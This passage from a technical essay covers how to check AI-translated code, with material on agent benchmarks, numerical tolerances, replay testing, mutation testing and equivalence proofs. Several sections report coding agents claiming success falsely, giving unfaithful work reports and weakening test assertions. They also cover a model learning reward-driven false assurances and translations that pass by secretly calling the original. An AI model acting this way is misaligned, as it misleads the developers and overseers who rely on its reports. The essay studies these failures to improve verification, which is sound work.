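Song and colleagues conclude that poor self-validation matters more than a limited budget. They note that average use per attempt varied 4.7-fold, from 1.31 million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 6.22 million for Claude Code, while pass rates varied 2.2-fold.

The contrast is weaker than it looks. The ratio of 2.2 is the best pass rate, 28.9 percent, divided by Gemini's 13.3 percent. Three other systems did worse than Gemini, and one of them passed nothing, so the full spread in pass rates is much larger. The systems also used different models, which affects both cost and quality.

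Comparing two agents that run the same model is more informative. Opus 4.7 passed 13 tasks in the researchers' own agent software, using 2.71 million tokens per attempt. In Claude Code, it passed 12 and used 2.3 times as many tokens. But 95.8 percent of Claude Code's tokens were cached text that the model had already processed, so the agent did not do 2.3 times as much new reasoning.

Claude Code's failing attempts used about three times as many tokens as passing attempts at the same task. The researchers attribute this to its own checks, which kept giving encouraging results on candidates that the evaluator would reject. Gemini, by contrast, used about a third as many tokens on failures as on successes. Across all systems, a typical failure used about as many tokens as a typical success.

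More attempts help if something other than the agent can recognise a correct result. Opus 4.7's pass rate rose to 46.7 percent with up to three attempts per task, but the evaluator identified which attempts were correct. An agent that considers nearly every attempt successful could not have picked out the correct ones.

### The same model writes the code and the test

A model that misunderstands a program while translating it may repeat the mistake when writing the test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this effect on short Python tasks with five models, most of them small. They collected faulty programs from each model and then had the same model write tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty code, detected about 14 percent of the faults, compared with 25 percent for tests written in a new conversation with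 only the task description.

When the model was shown both the code and the description, its tests detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, which suggests that it took its expected answers mainly from the code. Asking it to reason step by step, or to verify its tests afterwards, did not close the gap. Untested lines did not explain the gap either, because both sets of tests ran more than 95 percent of the code on average.

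Many tests reached the faulty behaviour but expected the wrong answer. An agent makes this mistake in translation if it runs the candidate on 1, 2, 3 and 4, gets 1.118 and writes that number into the test as the expected result. The test will then pass with the wrong divisor and fail if someone corrects it.

Shared misreadings are only part of the problem. Tests written without sight of the code still missed three quarters of the faults. Konstantinou and colleagues had selected faults that few of the reference tests detect, so the share missed would probably be lower for ordinary errors. Even so, a model doesn't learn the right answers by starting a fresh conversation.

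An agent's test can also miss an error of form. In later work on the benchmark, Song and colleagues describe a PyTorch program that returns a structured object and a candidate translation that returns only the array inside it. If the agent's test extracts the numbers from both outputs before comparing them, the test passes, but other code that expects the object fails.

### Limited ability or a missing signal?

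A stronger model makes fewer errors, but it doesn't necessarily detect the ones it makes. Cuadron and Gupta's benchmark separates avoiding errors from detecting them. It has 280 chains of 20 requests, each chain based on the history of a real project. The agent receives each request in a new conversation, works on the code it left earlier, and submits when it judges the request complete. Hidden tests grade the result, but the agent never receives the grade. The requests are for new behaviour rather than translation, but as in translation, the agent relies on its own checks.

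For five models, the researchers compared 300 wrong submissions with 300 correct ones:

| What the agent did | Wrong submissions | Correct submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Ran tests | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| Last test run passed | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Claimed success at the end | 79.3% | 69.7% |

The likelihood ratio for a passing last run is 73/78, or 0.94. With samples of this size, that is indistinguishable from 1, so an observer could not use the pass to judge whether the submission was correct. The tests were still useful, because the agents repaired many of the errors that their tests revealed, and those errors don't appear in the submissions.

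In at least 43 of the 300 wrong submissions, the agent had evidence of the error before it submitted. Its own output named a test that the submission later failed in hidden grading, and the last mention of that test still reported a failure.

Other agents had evidence of the existing behaviour and dismissed it. In a library for building command-line programs, GPT-5.6 had added three *decorators*, labels that a programmer puts above a function. Two of them could register a command on their own. The next request was to make all three work together on one function. The agent found the earlier code in the project's history but concluded that "there was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It changed the two decorators so that neither could register a command on its own, tested only the new combination and reported success. Two hidden tests from the previous request failed. An agent translating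 code can make the same mistake if it treats the source as a draft to improve.

To test whether agents could have fixed their errors, Cuadron and Gupta told them that verification had failed, but not where. The models then repaired 28 to 60 percent of the newly failing tests at the next request, compared with 8 to 30 percent without the message. Restarting from the same code without the message did not help, so the agents could already make the extra repairs and only needed to know that an error existed.

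The remaining errors look more like a lack of ability. When the researchers repeated the bare rejection for up to eight rounds with two of the models, more than 40 percent of the wrong submissions stayed wrong. Naming the failing tests a single time helped about as much as three rounds of rejection. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which the agent broke a test that had previously passed.

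A second agent cannot reliably replace such a signal. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong, and could write and run its own tests. Their verdicts were right 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong implementations, while the other three rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct ones. An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), found that language models were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people.

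### False reports in everyday work

Coding agents also make false reports about their work in ordinary use, though perhaps less often than on benchmarks, which contain unusually difficult tasks. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, comparing the claims in each report with the record of what the agent had done. Of these reports, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Some of these claims were minor, so the figure is not the share of tasks that failed.

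The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. Of these, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved, and only 6 percent misreported the result of a check. In a typical case, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a simulated client. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it hung when the user tried it with the real program. The sample favours errors that users can notice, so it would rarely include a wrong number in a well-formed tensor.

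Sometimes an agent delivers a different program from the one it checked. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, found nine final reports that conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. In four of them, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. An admission of failure therefore seems much more trustworthy than a claim of success.

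Training may encourage coding agents to claim success falsely. If a model is rewarded when visible tests pass, or when another model rates its report highly, then work that only looks successful can earn as much reward as a correct program. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the output of software tools, learned to add assurances of success to that output. This raised its scores from an automatic judge without making the simulation more accurate. The case shows that a reward can produce false assurances, although the model was not a coding agent.

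The weakened assertions in Anthropic's API migration also fit this explanation, because loosening a test turns a failure into a pass just as fixing the code does. But the agent may instead have weakened them because it judged the old ones too strict. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to train the same model with and without a reward for visible passes, then compare the tests and reports the two versions produce.

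There is also evidence against deliberate cheating as the usual cause. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small projects, each with a proper solution and a shortcut that only looked finished. In 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice. Those projects were simple enough for an agent to see that the shortcut was wrong. In the BLOOM conversion, by contrast, nothing in the agent's own test indicated that 0.245 was in the wrong field.

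## Comparing a translation with the running original

In the BLOOM conversion, the agent could have exposed its error by running the source on the same batch, which gives an ordinary loss of 12.49 instead of 0.245. Anyone who can still run the source can compare every part of a program this way. It helps to compare the parts in order, because an early error changes all the numbers after it.

### The procedure for a neural network

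1. Fix everything that can vary between runs, such as the random seed, the number format and the hardware, and turn off dropout. Run the source twice and check that the results repeat.
2. Run the source again and save its inputs, its weights, the output of each layer, the loss and the gradients.
3. Load the saved weights into the candidate, transposing them where the two libraries store them differently.
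4. Run the candidate on the saved inputs and compare the outputs layer by layer, from the first to the last.
5. Compare the loss, then the gradients, then the losses over a few training steps.
6. At the first difference that rounding can't explain, run that layer alone on the input it received in the source. If the results still differ, the error is in the layer. If they agree, the error is in how the candidate prepares the layer's input.
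7. Repair the error and repeat from step 4, then try other batch sizes and text lengths.

Liang and colleagues, whose agent works from such a recording, note that running the source also reveals behaviour that is easy to miss when reading it, such as padding that a library adds silently. Song and colleagues record their reference values on one type of GPU, in full 32-bit precision, and record them again whenever the source changes.

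Saved gradients take up as much space as the weights, so a model with seven billion float32 weights produces 28 GB of gradients for each batch. To reduce this, a tester can save the gradients of only a few layers or use a smaller model with the same kinds of layer.

Comparing only the final output can miss errors that cancel out. In the earlier example, a converter failed to transpose a square weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4). For the input (1, 1), the source's layer returns (3, 7) and the candidate's returns (4, 6). If the next layer adds its two inputs, both programs return 10. Comparing the first layer's outputs exposes the error. Testing another input can also expose it, since (1, 2) gives a final output of 16 in the source and 17 in the candidate.

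Comparing training steps can't replace comparing gradients. Many programs train with Adam, a method that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. If a weight's gradient is 6 in the source and 3 in the candidate, the first update is practically the same in both, because 6/6 and 3/3 are both 1. As long as every gradient is half as large as it should be, the later updates and the losses also agree. The error starts to matter when someone limits the size of the gradients or switches to another training method.

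### Replaying requests to a service

A web service has no layers to compare, and its response may depend on the clock, a database and other services. The tester therefore has to record the request, the time, the relevant state of the database and every reply from other services, such as the model replies in Anthropic's API migration. During the replay, both versions get these recorded values instead of live ones, which also keeps a replayed order from charging the customer's card again.

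Suppose a customer used a discount code one minute before it expired. If the tester replays the request the next morning with the real clock, both versions reject the code, so their outputs match even though neither has calculated the discount. Setting both clocks to the recorded time fixes this.

Some fields, such as order numbers, may still change from run to run. The tester can find them by sending the same request to the source twice. It is better to give both versions the same order-number generator, or at least to check the field's form. Leaving these fields out of the comparison is simpler, but then a candidate that returns an empty order number would pass. The tester should also compare what each version wrote to the database, because a service can return the right response and store the wrong record.

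### How much difference rounding can explain

Adding the same numbers in a different order can change more than the last digits of a result. In float32, numbers near 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

According to *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a correct GPU kernel may add the terms of a sum in any order, divide the work into blocks of any size, and use an instruction that multiplies and adds with one rounding instead of two. However, it may not store intermediate results in a less precise format than the specification allows.

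A candidate can also differ from the source because it is more accurate. One kernel in Liger-Kernel, a library of fast GPU code, was closer to the exact result than its reference, the Hugging Face code, and it passes a test against exact arithmetic. A contract that requires Hugging Face's own numbers has to include that code's rounding steps. With those steps included, the test in *Beyond atol and rtol* had to accept such a wide range of results that it could no longer detect the difference between the kernel and the Hugging Face code.

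Most projects use a simpler rule. NumPy's *allclose* function, like KernelBench, allows a difference of up to the absolute tolerance plus the relative tolerance times the source's value. Liang and colleagues used this function with their absolute tolerance of 0.0000001. For values just above 1, where neighbouring float32 numbers are 0.00000012 apart, this tolerance by itself accepts only identical results. Between 0.25 and 0.5, where the numbers are closer together, it accepts results up to three float32 steps apart.

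But *allclose* adds a relative tolerance of 0.00001 by default. For a source value of 1, the largest allowed difference is then 0.0000101, or about 85 rounding steps. Liang and colleagues' definition of equivalence includes no relative tolerance, so they may have set the relative tolerance to zero. Rounding could plausibly explain some of their failures only if they did.

With its default settings, the function also treats 0.000000001 and 0.000000002 as equal, and NumPy's documentation has a warning against using the default absolute tolerance for values much smaller than 1. It broadcasts arrays of compatible shapes, so a candidate that returns the single number 0.5 passes against a source that returns an array of a thousand 0.5s. The corresponding function in PyTorch's *torch.testing* raises an error if the shapes or dtypes differ.

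PyTorch also chooses its default tolerances by number format. In a blog post on these defaults, drisspg (2025) compared the relative tolerances with the largest relative error that rounding a single number can cause:

| Format | Largest error from one rounding | PyTorch's relative tolerance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.0039 | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| float16 | 0.00049 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| float32 | 0.00000006 | 0.0000013 | 21.8 |
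| float64 | 1.1 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 0.0000001 | 900 million |

drisspg looked for a derivation of these values and didn't find one. Some margin is necessary because a calculation rounds many times, but no single margin suits every calculation. In a sum of a thousand positive float32 numbers, the relative error can in theory reach about 0.00006, or 46 times PyTorch's relative tolerance. It is usually far smaller, because some roundings go up and others go down.

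It also matters how a test combines the two tolerances. For bfloat16 programs, the first version of Song and colleagues' benchmark set both at 0.04. The same two numbers give different verdicts under different rules:

| Source | Candidate | Absolute limit of 0.04 | Relative limit of 4% | NumPy's sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | pass | fail | pass |
| 1 | 1.05 | fail | fail | pass |
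| 100 | 103 | fail | pass | pass |
| 0.0000025 | 0 | pass | fail | pass |

In the first row, the relative limit rejects a difference of 0.001. If most of the tensor's values are near 1, this difference is negligible and the rejection is a false alarm. The last row is the softmax task from the GPU benchmark, where all the values are tiny and an output of zeros is completely wrong. Of the three rules, only the relative limit correctly rejects this output. A tester can handle both cases by dividing the size of the whole error by the size of the whole tensor.

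### Setting the limit from the source

Rounding errors build up as numbers pass through a network, so an error limit that suits the first layer may be too strict for the last. If each of ten layers doubles any error in its input, an error of 0.0000001 at the start grows to about 0.0001 at the end. *TTrace* (2025) avoids a fixed limit for this reason in its tool for finding bugs in training programs that run on many chips. The tool runs the reference program twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the inputs. It uses the differences between the two runs to estimate how far rounding alone might move each tensor, and bases its limits on that estimate.

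This requires one extra run of the source. It works less well when the source is unstable, because small changes then cause large differences, and the resulting wide limits can hide real errors.

The revised benchmark by Song and colleagues replaces most limits with continuous scores. The formula for single numbers appeared earlier. For two arrays *a* and *b*, the evaluator first calculates

$$\text{closeness}=1-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert+\lVert b\rVert},$$

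where ‖*a*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares in *a*. It multiplies the closeness by the cosine similarity and takes the square root:

| Source | Candidate | Cosine similarity | Closeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 6, 8 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.816 |
| 3, 4 | 4, 3 | 0.96 | 0.859 | 0.908 |
| 3, 4 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0.001 | 1, 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.9995 | 0.99975 |

The first row shows an improvement on cosine similarity, which can't detect that every value has doubled. An output of zeros always scores 0, however small the source's values are. But the score can still miss an error in a small value. In the last row, one entry has doubled from 0.001 to 0.002, yet the score is above the 0.999 or so that correct translations typically reach. If the source returned only 0.001 and the translation only 0.002, the score would be 0.333.

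For *logits*, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities, the evaluator compares the probabilities instead. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the score stays at 1. Doubling the logits 0 and 1 raises the probability of the second option from 73 to 88 percent, which lowers the score to 0.974, although the cosine similarity of the logits is still 1.

Continuous scores are useful during repair because they show whether a change brought the candidate closer to the source. A fixed threshold can't distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. But an average score can mislead a tester who is deciding whether to use the candidate. If 99 checks score 0.999 and one scores 0, the average is 0.989, which looks like a small loss of accuracy. The tester should also look at the lowest score and compare it with the score the source gets when checked against a slightly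 disturbed run of itself.

### Keeping the source out of the candidate

A translation that secretly calls the original program passes every value check, and one that looks up the original's recorded outputs passes if the test uses only the recorded inputs. Matching values are therefore evidence of a correct translation only if the translation computes them without using the original program or its recorded outputs.

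Song and colleagues' revised benchmark tests candidate programs offline, without PyTorch or the original model libraries. Each candidate must convert the published weights itself, and the benchmark keeps the recorded outputs out of the environment where the agent works. With network access, a program might download what it lacks. A program may also run on its author's machine only because a library or model left over from development is still stored there.

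The same method works for other programs. A team that moves a service from Python to Rust can test the Rust version on a machine without Python. This requires a second environment and is somewhat inconvenient, because the two versions can no longer run side by side and have to exchange their results through files.

### Planting bugs to test the test

A comparison that finds no differences may have missed some. Mutation testing, introduced earlier, measures how much a comparison misses by planting known bugs. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) applied it to its own tests, starting from Rust code that agreed with the C source and changing one thing at a time, such as an operator or a constant. It counted a bug as caught only if the changed program crashed or gave a wrong output on an input for which the C standard defines the result.

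They used these tests to re-examine the output of several translation systems and found 160 defects. Every system had released some defective translations, and the built-in checks in seven systems had accepted some of them. Most of the defects (121) appeared only on inputs that the system's own check had never run. Ludwig and colleagues found the same weakness in developers' test inputs for GPU programs.

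Planted bugs also allow a rough estimate of how many real ones remain. Suppose a test catches 80 of 100 planted bugs and also finds 8 real ones. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the 8 are about 80 percent of the total:

$$\frac{8}{80/100}=10,$$

so about two are still there. The estimate is probably too low, because a changed operator is often easier to detect than a misunderstanding of the source. On the other hand, some planted bugs are impossible to catch because they change nothing. A loop that counts up from 0 in steps of one stops at the same point whether its condition is `i < 10` or `i != 10`.

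The revised PyTorch-to-JAX benchmark's developers planted bugs to see whether the checks would miss them. They also submitted their own JAX solution unaltered to see whether the checks would reject correct code. The solution failed at least one check on 11 tasks, all of them training tasks. Those failures don't show whether the checks are too strict or the solution has small errors, and the developers treat the solution as imperfect.

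Planting bugs takes mostly computing time, since the whole comparison has to run once for each bug. This is trivial for a function that runs in milliseconds, but with a training run that takes an hour, a hundred bugs take a hundred hours.

### An agent that keeps comparing

Song and colleagues used these ideas to build TwinHarness, software that makes a coding agent compare its translation with the source while it works. It divides the work among three roles. A Diagnoser examines the differences and chooses at most three to repair next. A Migrator is the only role allowed to edit the code. A Verifier then runs both programs and records which behaviours it has confirmed. The Verifier has to write its own comparison, because the Migrator's tests may contain the same misunderstanding as its code.

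The Verifier works out how other code uses the source's result, for example which field it reads, and then uses the candidate's result in the same way. It counts a behaviour as confirmed only if it can cite a run that shows it. The automatic checks that accompany the three roles have three possible outcomes: "established", "violated" and "not established". If a check fails to run properly, the result is "not established", so a crash in the test doesn't count for or against the candidate.

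TwinHarness raised the scores of all four combinations tested:

| Agent | Without TwinHarness | With TwinHarness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 0.649 | 0.723 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 0.408 | 0.467 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.102 | 0.222 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.087 | 0.217 |

For Claude Code with Opus 5, the gain closes a little over a fifth of the gap to the known-good solution's 0.980. Extra editing alone doesn't explain the gain, since OpenCode with the same model fell from 0.676 to about 0.60 when it simply continued working. Its second round made 22 of the 63 candidates worse, while a second round of TwinHarness made 2 worse, improved 11 and left 50 about the same.

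The experiment can't show which part of TwinHarness helped. The agent got information from the running source, but it also got separate roles and a list of confirmed behaviours it should not break. The two methods also started their second rounds from different candidates. The ordinary agents could run PyTorch too, so the benefit may come from requiring the comparison.

### Judging functions without a common test system

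Comparing functions written in two languages usually requires software that converts each input and output from one language to the other. Oxidizer, the Go-to-Rust translator described earlier, has about 19,000 lines of code and handles only that pair. *MATCHFIXAGENT* (Ibrahimzada, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) replaced most of this software with language-model agents. The tool has 1,650 lines and supports six language pairs.

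MatchFixAgent first compares the two functions' order of execution, data flow, inputs and outputs, library calls, error handling and stated or implied purpose. A coding agent then uses these six comparisons to write tests in both languages, runs them and tries to repair the translation if they reveal a difference. Another agent reviews the evidence and gives a verdict.

The researchers tested MatchFixAgent on 2,219 pairs of functions from 24 projects, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. They compared its verdicts with those of three earlier tools and with the unit tests in RustRepoTrans, a collection of Rust translations written by people. MatchFixAgent produced a verdict for 99.2 percent of the pairs, compared with 71.6 percent for the earlier methods, which often had no test for a function or crashed while converting data. Where both produced a verdict, the verdicts matched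 72.8 percent of the time.

Two of the researchers then reviewed 145 of the disagreements by hand and found that MatchFixAgent was right in 60.7 percent of them. The share ranged from 84.1 percent against Oxidizer to 12.5 percent on RustRepoTrans. In one case, Oxidizer had accepted a function that measures how much two texts differ. The Go code counts characters and the Rust code counts bytes, so for "é" and "e" the Go result is 2 and the Rust result is 3. The project's tests used only unaccented text, but MatchFixAgent wrote a test that included an accented character.

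The reviewers also checked 110 verdicts on which the methods agreed and found 106 correct. Combining the two samples gives a rough accuracy for each side:

$$0.728\times0.964+0.272\times0.607\approx0.87,\qquad 0.728\times0.964+0.272\times0.393\approx0.81.$$

On pairs where both gave a verdict, MatchFixAgent was therefore right about 87 percent of the time and the earlier methods about 81 percent. These are estimates, because the reviewers sampled at most a few cases of each kind from each project.

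Of MatchFixAgent's 36 wrong verdicts on the three earlier tools' projects, 23 came from hallucination by the language model and another seven relied on inputs that can't occur. For example, one function adds a sentence to a numbered table. If the table contains only an entry numbered 1, the Go version returns 0 and the Rust version returns 1. But the program always numbers its entries in sequence, so the table is never in that state.

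MatchFixAgent repaired 134 of 265 faulty translations (50.6 percent), against 49 (18.5 percent) for the earlier methods, but this comparison is weaker than it looks. All 49 of the earlier methods' repairs come from RustRepoTrans, because the other three tools had no published repair results and Ibrahimzada and colleagues couldn't get them to repair anything. On RustRepoTrans alone, MatchFixAgent repaired 38.8 percent, against 28.8 percent for the earlier method.

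The researchers also report that a plain coding agent, without the six analyses and the separate test writer, was 42.3 percent less accurate than MatchFixAgent. They measured this on pairs for which MatchFixAgent and the earlier method gave the same verdict, so MatchFixAgent scored 100 percent by definition. On the 145 disputed pairs, where people determined the right answer, the plain agent was right about 51 percent of the time and MatchFixAgent 60.7 percent.

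A verdict took 309 seconds and cost $1.22 on average, so checking a project with 10,000 functions would cost about $12,000. That is little compared with the cost of months of work on a converter for a new language pair. But the tool is wrong on roughly one pair in eight, so it is better suited to finding suspicious functions than to approving a translation.

### Limits, and what they cost to address

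The most obvious limit of this comparison is that it leaves some inputs untested. If the two programs agree on *n* random inputs, the share *p* of inputs on which they differ is probably small. The chance of missing the error every time is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 500 matching inputs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the programs differ on fewer than 0.6 percent of inputs. Getting below one in a million requires three million matching inputs, which would take 50 minutes for a function that runs in a millisecond and 57 years for a ten-minute training run.

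The calculation applies only to inputs chosen in the same way as the tested ones, and translations often do worse on tests that weren't used in producing them. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a translation of MuJS, a program that runs JavaScript. The Rust version passed 8,268 (84 percent) of the 9,853 tests that the C original passes in a large JavaScript test suite. These tests had played no part in the translation. Existing suites like this one take almost no effort to run, but few programs have one.

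Comparing a translation with its source also can't reveal errors in the source, which Liang and colleagues assume is correct. Some checks don't depend on the source, such as whether probabilities add up to 1 or whether a transfer leaves the total amount of money unchanged. These take little compute, but someone who knows the subject has to write them. When such a check finds an error in the source, it is usually safest to copy the error into the translation, finish the comparison, and then correct it as a separate change. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a new difference comes from the correction or from the translation.

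COBOL programs often depend on old mainframes, so sometimes nobody can run the source. *SEDCoT* (2026) therefore compiled its COBOL sources with GnuCOBOL, a free compiler for ordinary computers, and used the compiled programs' output as the oracle. It tested each translation on 500 inputs altered with shuffled values, extra spaces or unprintable characters. No translation passed all 500, even though the inputs reached only 53 percent of the programs' branches.

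A stand-in can also differ from the original system. IBM mainframes normally sort letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits before letters. A mainframe would therefore put the account code B7 before 7B, and a stand-in with ordinary settings would put 7B first. A translation that matches the stand-in would process the accounts in the wrong order. Old input files and the reports that the mainframe produced from them can reveal such differences, but finding and cleaning these records takes staff time, and they cover only cases that have already occurred.

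Finally, a team may want the new program to behave differently. Ibrahimzada and colleagues left 11 disagreements out of their review because the correct Rust translation deliberately departed from its source. In another case, a C function checks that its input exists and returns a copy of a folder name, while the Rust version skips the check and returns a read-only reference. MatchFixAgent counted this difference as an error, but a developer wouldn't, because Rust's types make the check and the copy unnecessary.

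When a translation is meant to change some outputs, excluding them from the comparison is easy but leaves them untested. It is safer to apply the intended change to the original's result and compare the translation with that. For example, if the original cuts a tax of 1.49925 dollars to 1.49 and the translation should round to the nearest cent, the test can take the unrounded amount from the original and expect 1.50. Someone has to write such a rule for each intended change and decide whether each unexpected difference is an error or an intended change that nobody wrote down.

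## Proving that a translation is equivalent

A proof can show that two programs are equivalent on every input, not just the ones tested. No method can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, but a proof is often possible for a particular pair.

*Translation validation* means proving that a particular translated program is equivalent to its source, without proving that the translator always works. This suits language models, because nobody can prove that one will translate every program correctly. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman introduced the approach in *Translation Validation* (1998). They demonstrated it on one program translated from the language Signal to C, according to *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* (2026).

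### Rewriting both programs until they meet

One way to prove two programs equal is to rewrite them with algebraic rules until they have the same form. Suppose the source computes (*x* + *y*) × 2 and the candidate computes 2 × *y* + 2 × *x*. Three rules turn one into the other:

| Rule | Source after applying the rule |
|---|---|
| *a* × *b* = *b* × *a* | 2 × (*x* + *y*) |
| *a* × (*b* + *c*) = *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* | 2 × *x* + 2 × *y* |
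| *a* + *b* = *b* + *a* | 2 × *y* + 2 × *x* |

A computer can't determine in advance which rule to apply first, and a bad choice can lead away from the goal. An *e-graph* makes this choice unnecessary by keeping every form. It groups equal expressions into classes, and applying a rule adds a new form to a class without removing any. In the example, each row of the table adds a new form to the source's class. The last form is already in the candidate's class, so the two classes merge, which proves that the programs agree for all *x* and *y*.

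An e-graph can hold many expressions in little space because its entries refer to classes instead of complete expressions. If a program contains ten separate sums of two terms, it has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 versions that differ only in the order of the terms within each sum. The e-graph needs two entries for each sum, or 20 in all.

If the two classes never merge, the programs may still be equal. Without the rule *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*, for example, the proof above would fail.

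### Asking a solver for a difference

The other method searches for an input on which the programs differ. An *SMT solver* takes a formula and tries either to find values that make it true or to prove that there are none. Take the earlier example of a source that adds one to a byte but stays at 255, and a candidate that wraps around to 0:

1. Write the source as a formula: *s* is 255 if *x* is 255, and *x* + 1 otherwise.
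2. Write the candidate as a formula: *c* is the remainder of *x* + 1 after division by 256.
3. Ask the solver for a whole number *x* from 0 to 255 for which *s* and *c* differ.

For every *x* below 255, both formulas give *x* + 1, so the solver can rule out all these values together. At 255, *s* is 255 and *c* is 0, so the solver returns 255 as a *counterexample*. Once someone repairs the candidate, the solver reports that no counterexample exists, which proves the programs equivalent. The solver may also run out of time, in which case equivalence is neither proved nor disproved.

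One could simply try all 256 bytes, but the same reasoning also works for tensors of any size. Kothari, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Axon*, describe an optimiser that turns tensor programs into code for Amazon's Trainium chips and uses a solver to check each change it makes. In one program, the source multiplies each row *i* of a matrix *X* by a number *r*<sub>i</sub> and then multiplies the result by a matrix *W*. Axon considers doing the matrix multiplication first. It checks two conditions:

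- **Shape.** If *X* has *M* rows and *K* columns and *W* has *K* rows and *N* columns, both orders return *M* rows and *N* columns.
- **Values.** For every row *i* and column *j*, the two results must be equal:

$$\sum_k (X_{ik}\,r_i)\,W_{kj}=r_i\sum_k X_{ik}W_{kj}.$$

The number *r*<sub>i</sub> is the same for every *k*, so it can move outside the sum. The solver confirms this for matrices of all sizes, and Axon accepts the change.

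A change can also meet the first condition and fail the second. SiLU, a function that many networks apply between layers, computes *x*/(1 + *e*<sup>−x</sup>). If *x* is 1, applying SiLU and then doubling gives 1.46, but doubling first and then applying SiLU gives 1.76. The shapes agree, but Axon rejects the change because the solver can't prove the values equal. Axon rejects every change it can't prove equivalent. This includes some valid changes, because Axon gives the solver very few facts about exponentials.

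### Proofs for neural networks

For large networks, the hard part of the rewriting method is finding the rules. Emerge, which Zhan and colleagues used to compare vLLM and Transformers, derives its rules by running both implementations on the same input. In GPT-2, it first finds that one program stores the weights as the transpose of the other's. Once it records this relation in an e-graph, the identical operations at the start of both programs merge automatically.

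Next, Emerge looks for steps that look different but return the same numbers, within a tolerance of 0.01. Transformers calls a function named *addmm*, which computes *b* + *ac*, and vLLM calls *linear*, which transposes its weight matrix before multiplying. From the matching results, Emerge proposes a general rule:

$$\text{linear}(a,\ \text{transpose}(c),\ b)=\text{addmm}(b,\ a,\ c).$$

One matching result doesn't prove a rule, so Emerge tries to confirm the rule with a solver. If the solver can't handle the functions involved, Emerge tests the rule on random inputs instead, as it did for this one.

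Emerge reported equivalence for implementations of five models, taking from 11 seconds for a small GPT-2 to 350 seconds for a Mistral model with 12 billion parameters. It used 86 rules, counting a rule again for each model that needed it. The solver proved 64 of them, and the other 22 passed only random tests. A proof for a whole model that uses one of those 22 rules is only as reliable as the tests behind that rule, although Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong verdict from a tested rule. Emerge also covers only the path that the program took during the run, and two of the three known bugs it missed were in branches that the inputs did not trigger.

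*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes Scalify, a tool that relies on rules written by people. It compares a model that runs on one device with a version that divides the work among many. In one bug the paper describes, Amazon's software reshaped a tensor but left out a necessary transpose. The result had the right shape but its values were in the wrong order, as in the earlier example with a 2-by-3 matrix. Scalify can detect this without calculating any values because it tracks where each dimension came from.

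Scalify verified Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, in 2 minutes and 37 seconds on a six-core processor. It was this fast partly because it reuses its analysis of repeated layers, and because larger tensors don't make the graph of operations larger. It detected 17 of 19 known bugs that the researchers reproduced and found five new ones in Amazon's software. The two bugs it missed arose outside the graph. Scalify can also fail to verify a correct program, because its rules don't cover every valid rewrite.

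### What a proof over real numbers leaves out

Axon's proofs treat the numbers in a program as real numbers, which never need rounding. Kothari and colleagues chose this because it makes the proofs much faster. For the change that moves the row multiplication past the matrix multiplication, the solver took 0.15 seconds with real numbers and 247.75 seconds with floating-point numbers, about 1,650 times as long. Four minutes per change is too slow for an optimiser that considers many changes.

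But rounding isn't the only thing that a proof over real numbers ignores. The row multiplication in Axon's example comes from a normalisation step, which divides each row by its root mean square. For the row (200, 200), this is 200. If the next step multiplies the row by a column of weights (200, 200), the two orders give:

| Order | First result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Normalise, then multiply | (1, 1) | 1 × 200 + 1 × 200 = 400 |
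| Multiply, then normalise | 200 × 200 + 200 × 200 = 80,000 | 80,000 / 200 = 400 |

Over the real numbers, both are 400. However, the largest finite number in fp16 is 65,504, so a candidate that stores the 80,000 in this format gets infinity, and dividing infinity by 200 still gives infinity. The proof is correct, but the candidate fails on this row. In float32, 80,000 does not overflow.

Axon therefore also runs the finished code on random float32 inputs and compares the results with a reference, using absolute and relative tolerances of 0.0001. The proof covers all inputs but doesn't account for rounding, which the tests check on only a few inputs. Both can miss an error that appears only when a rare input overflows or makes large terms cancel.

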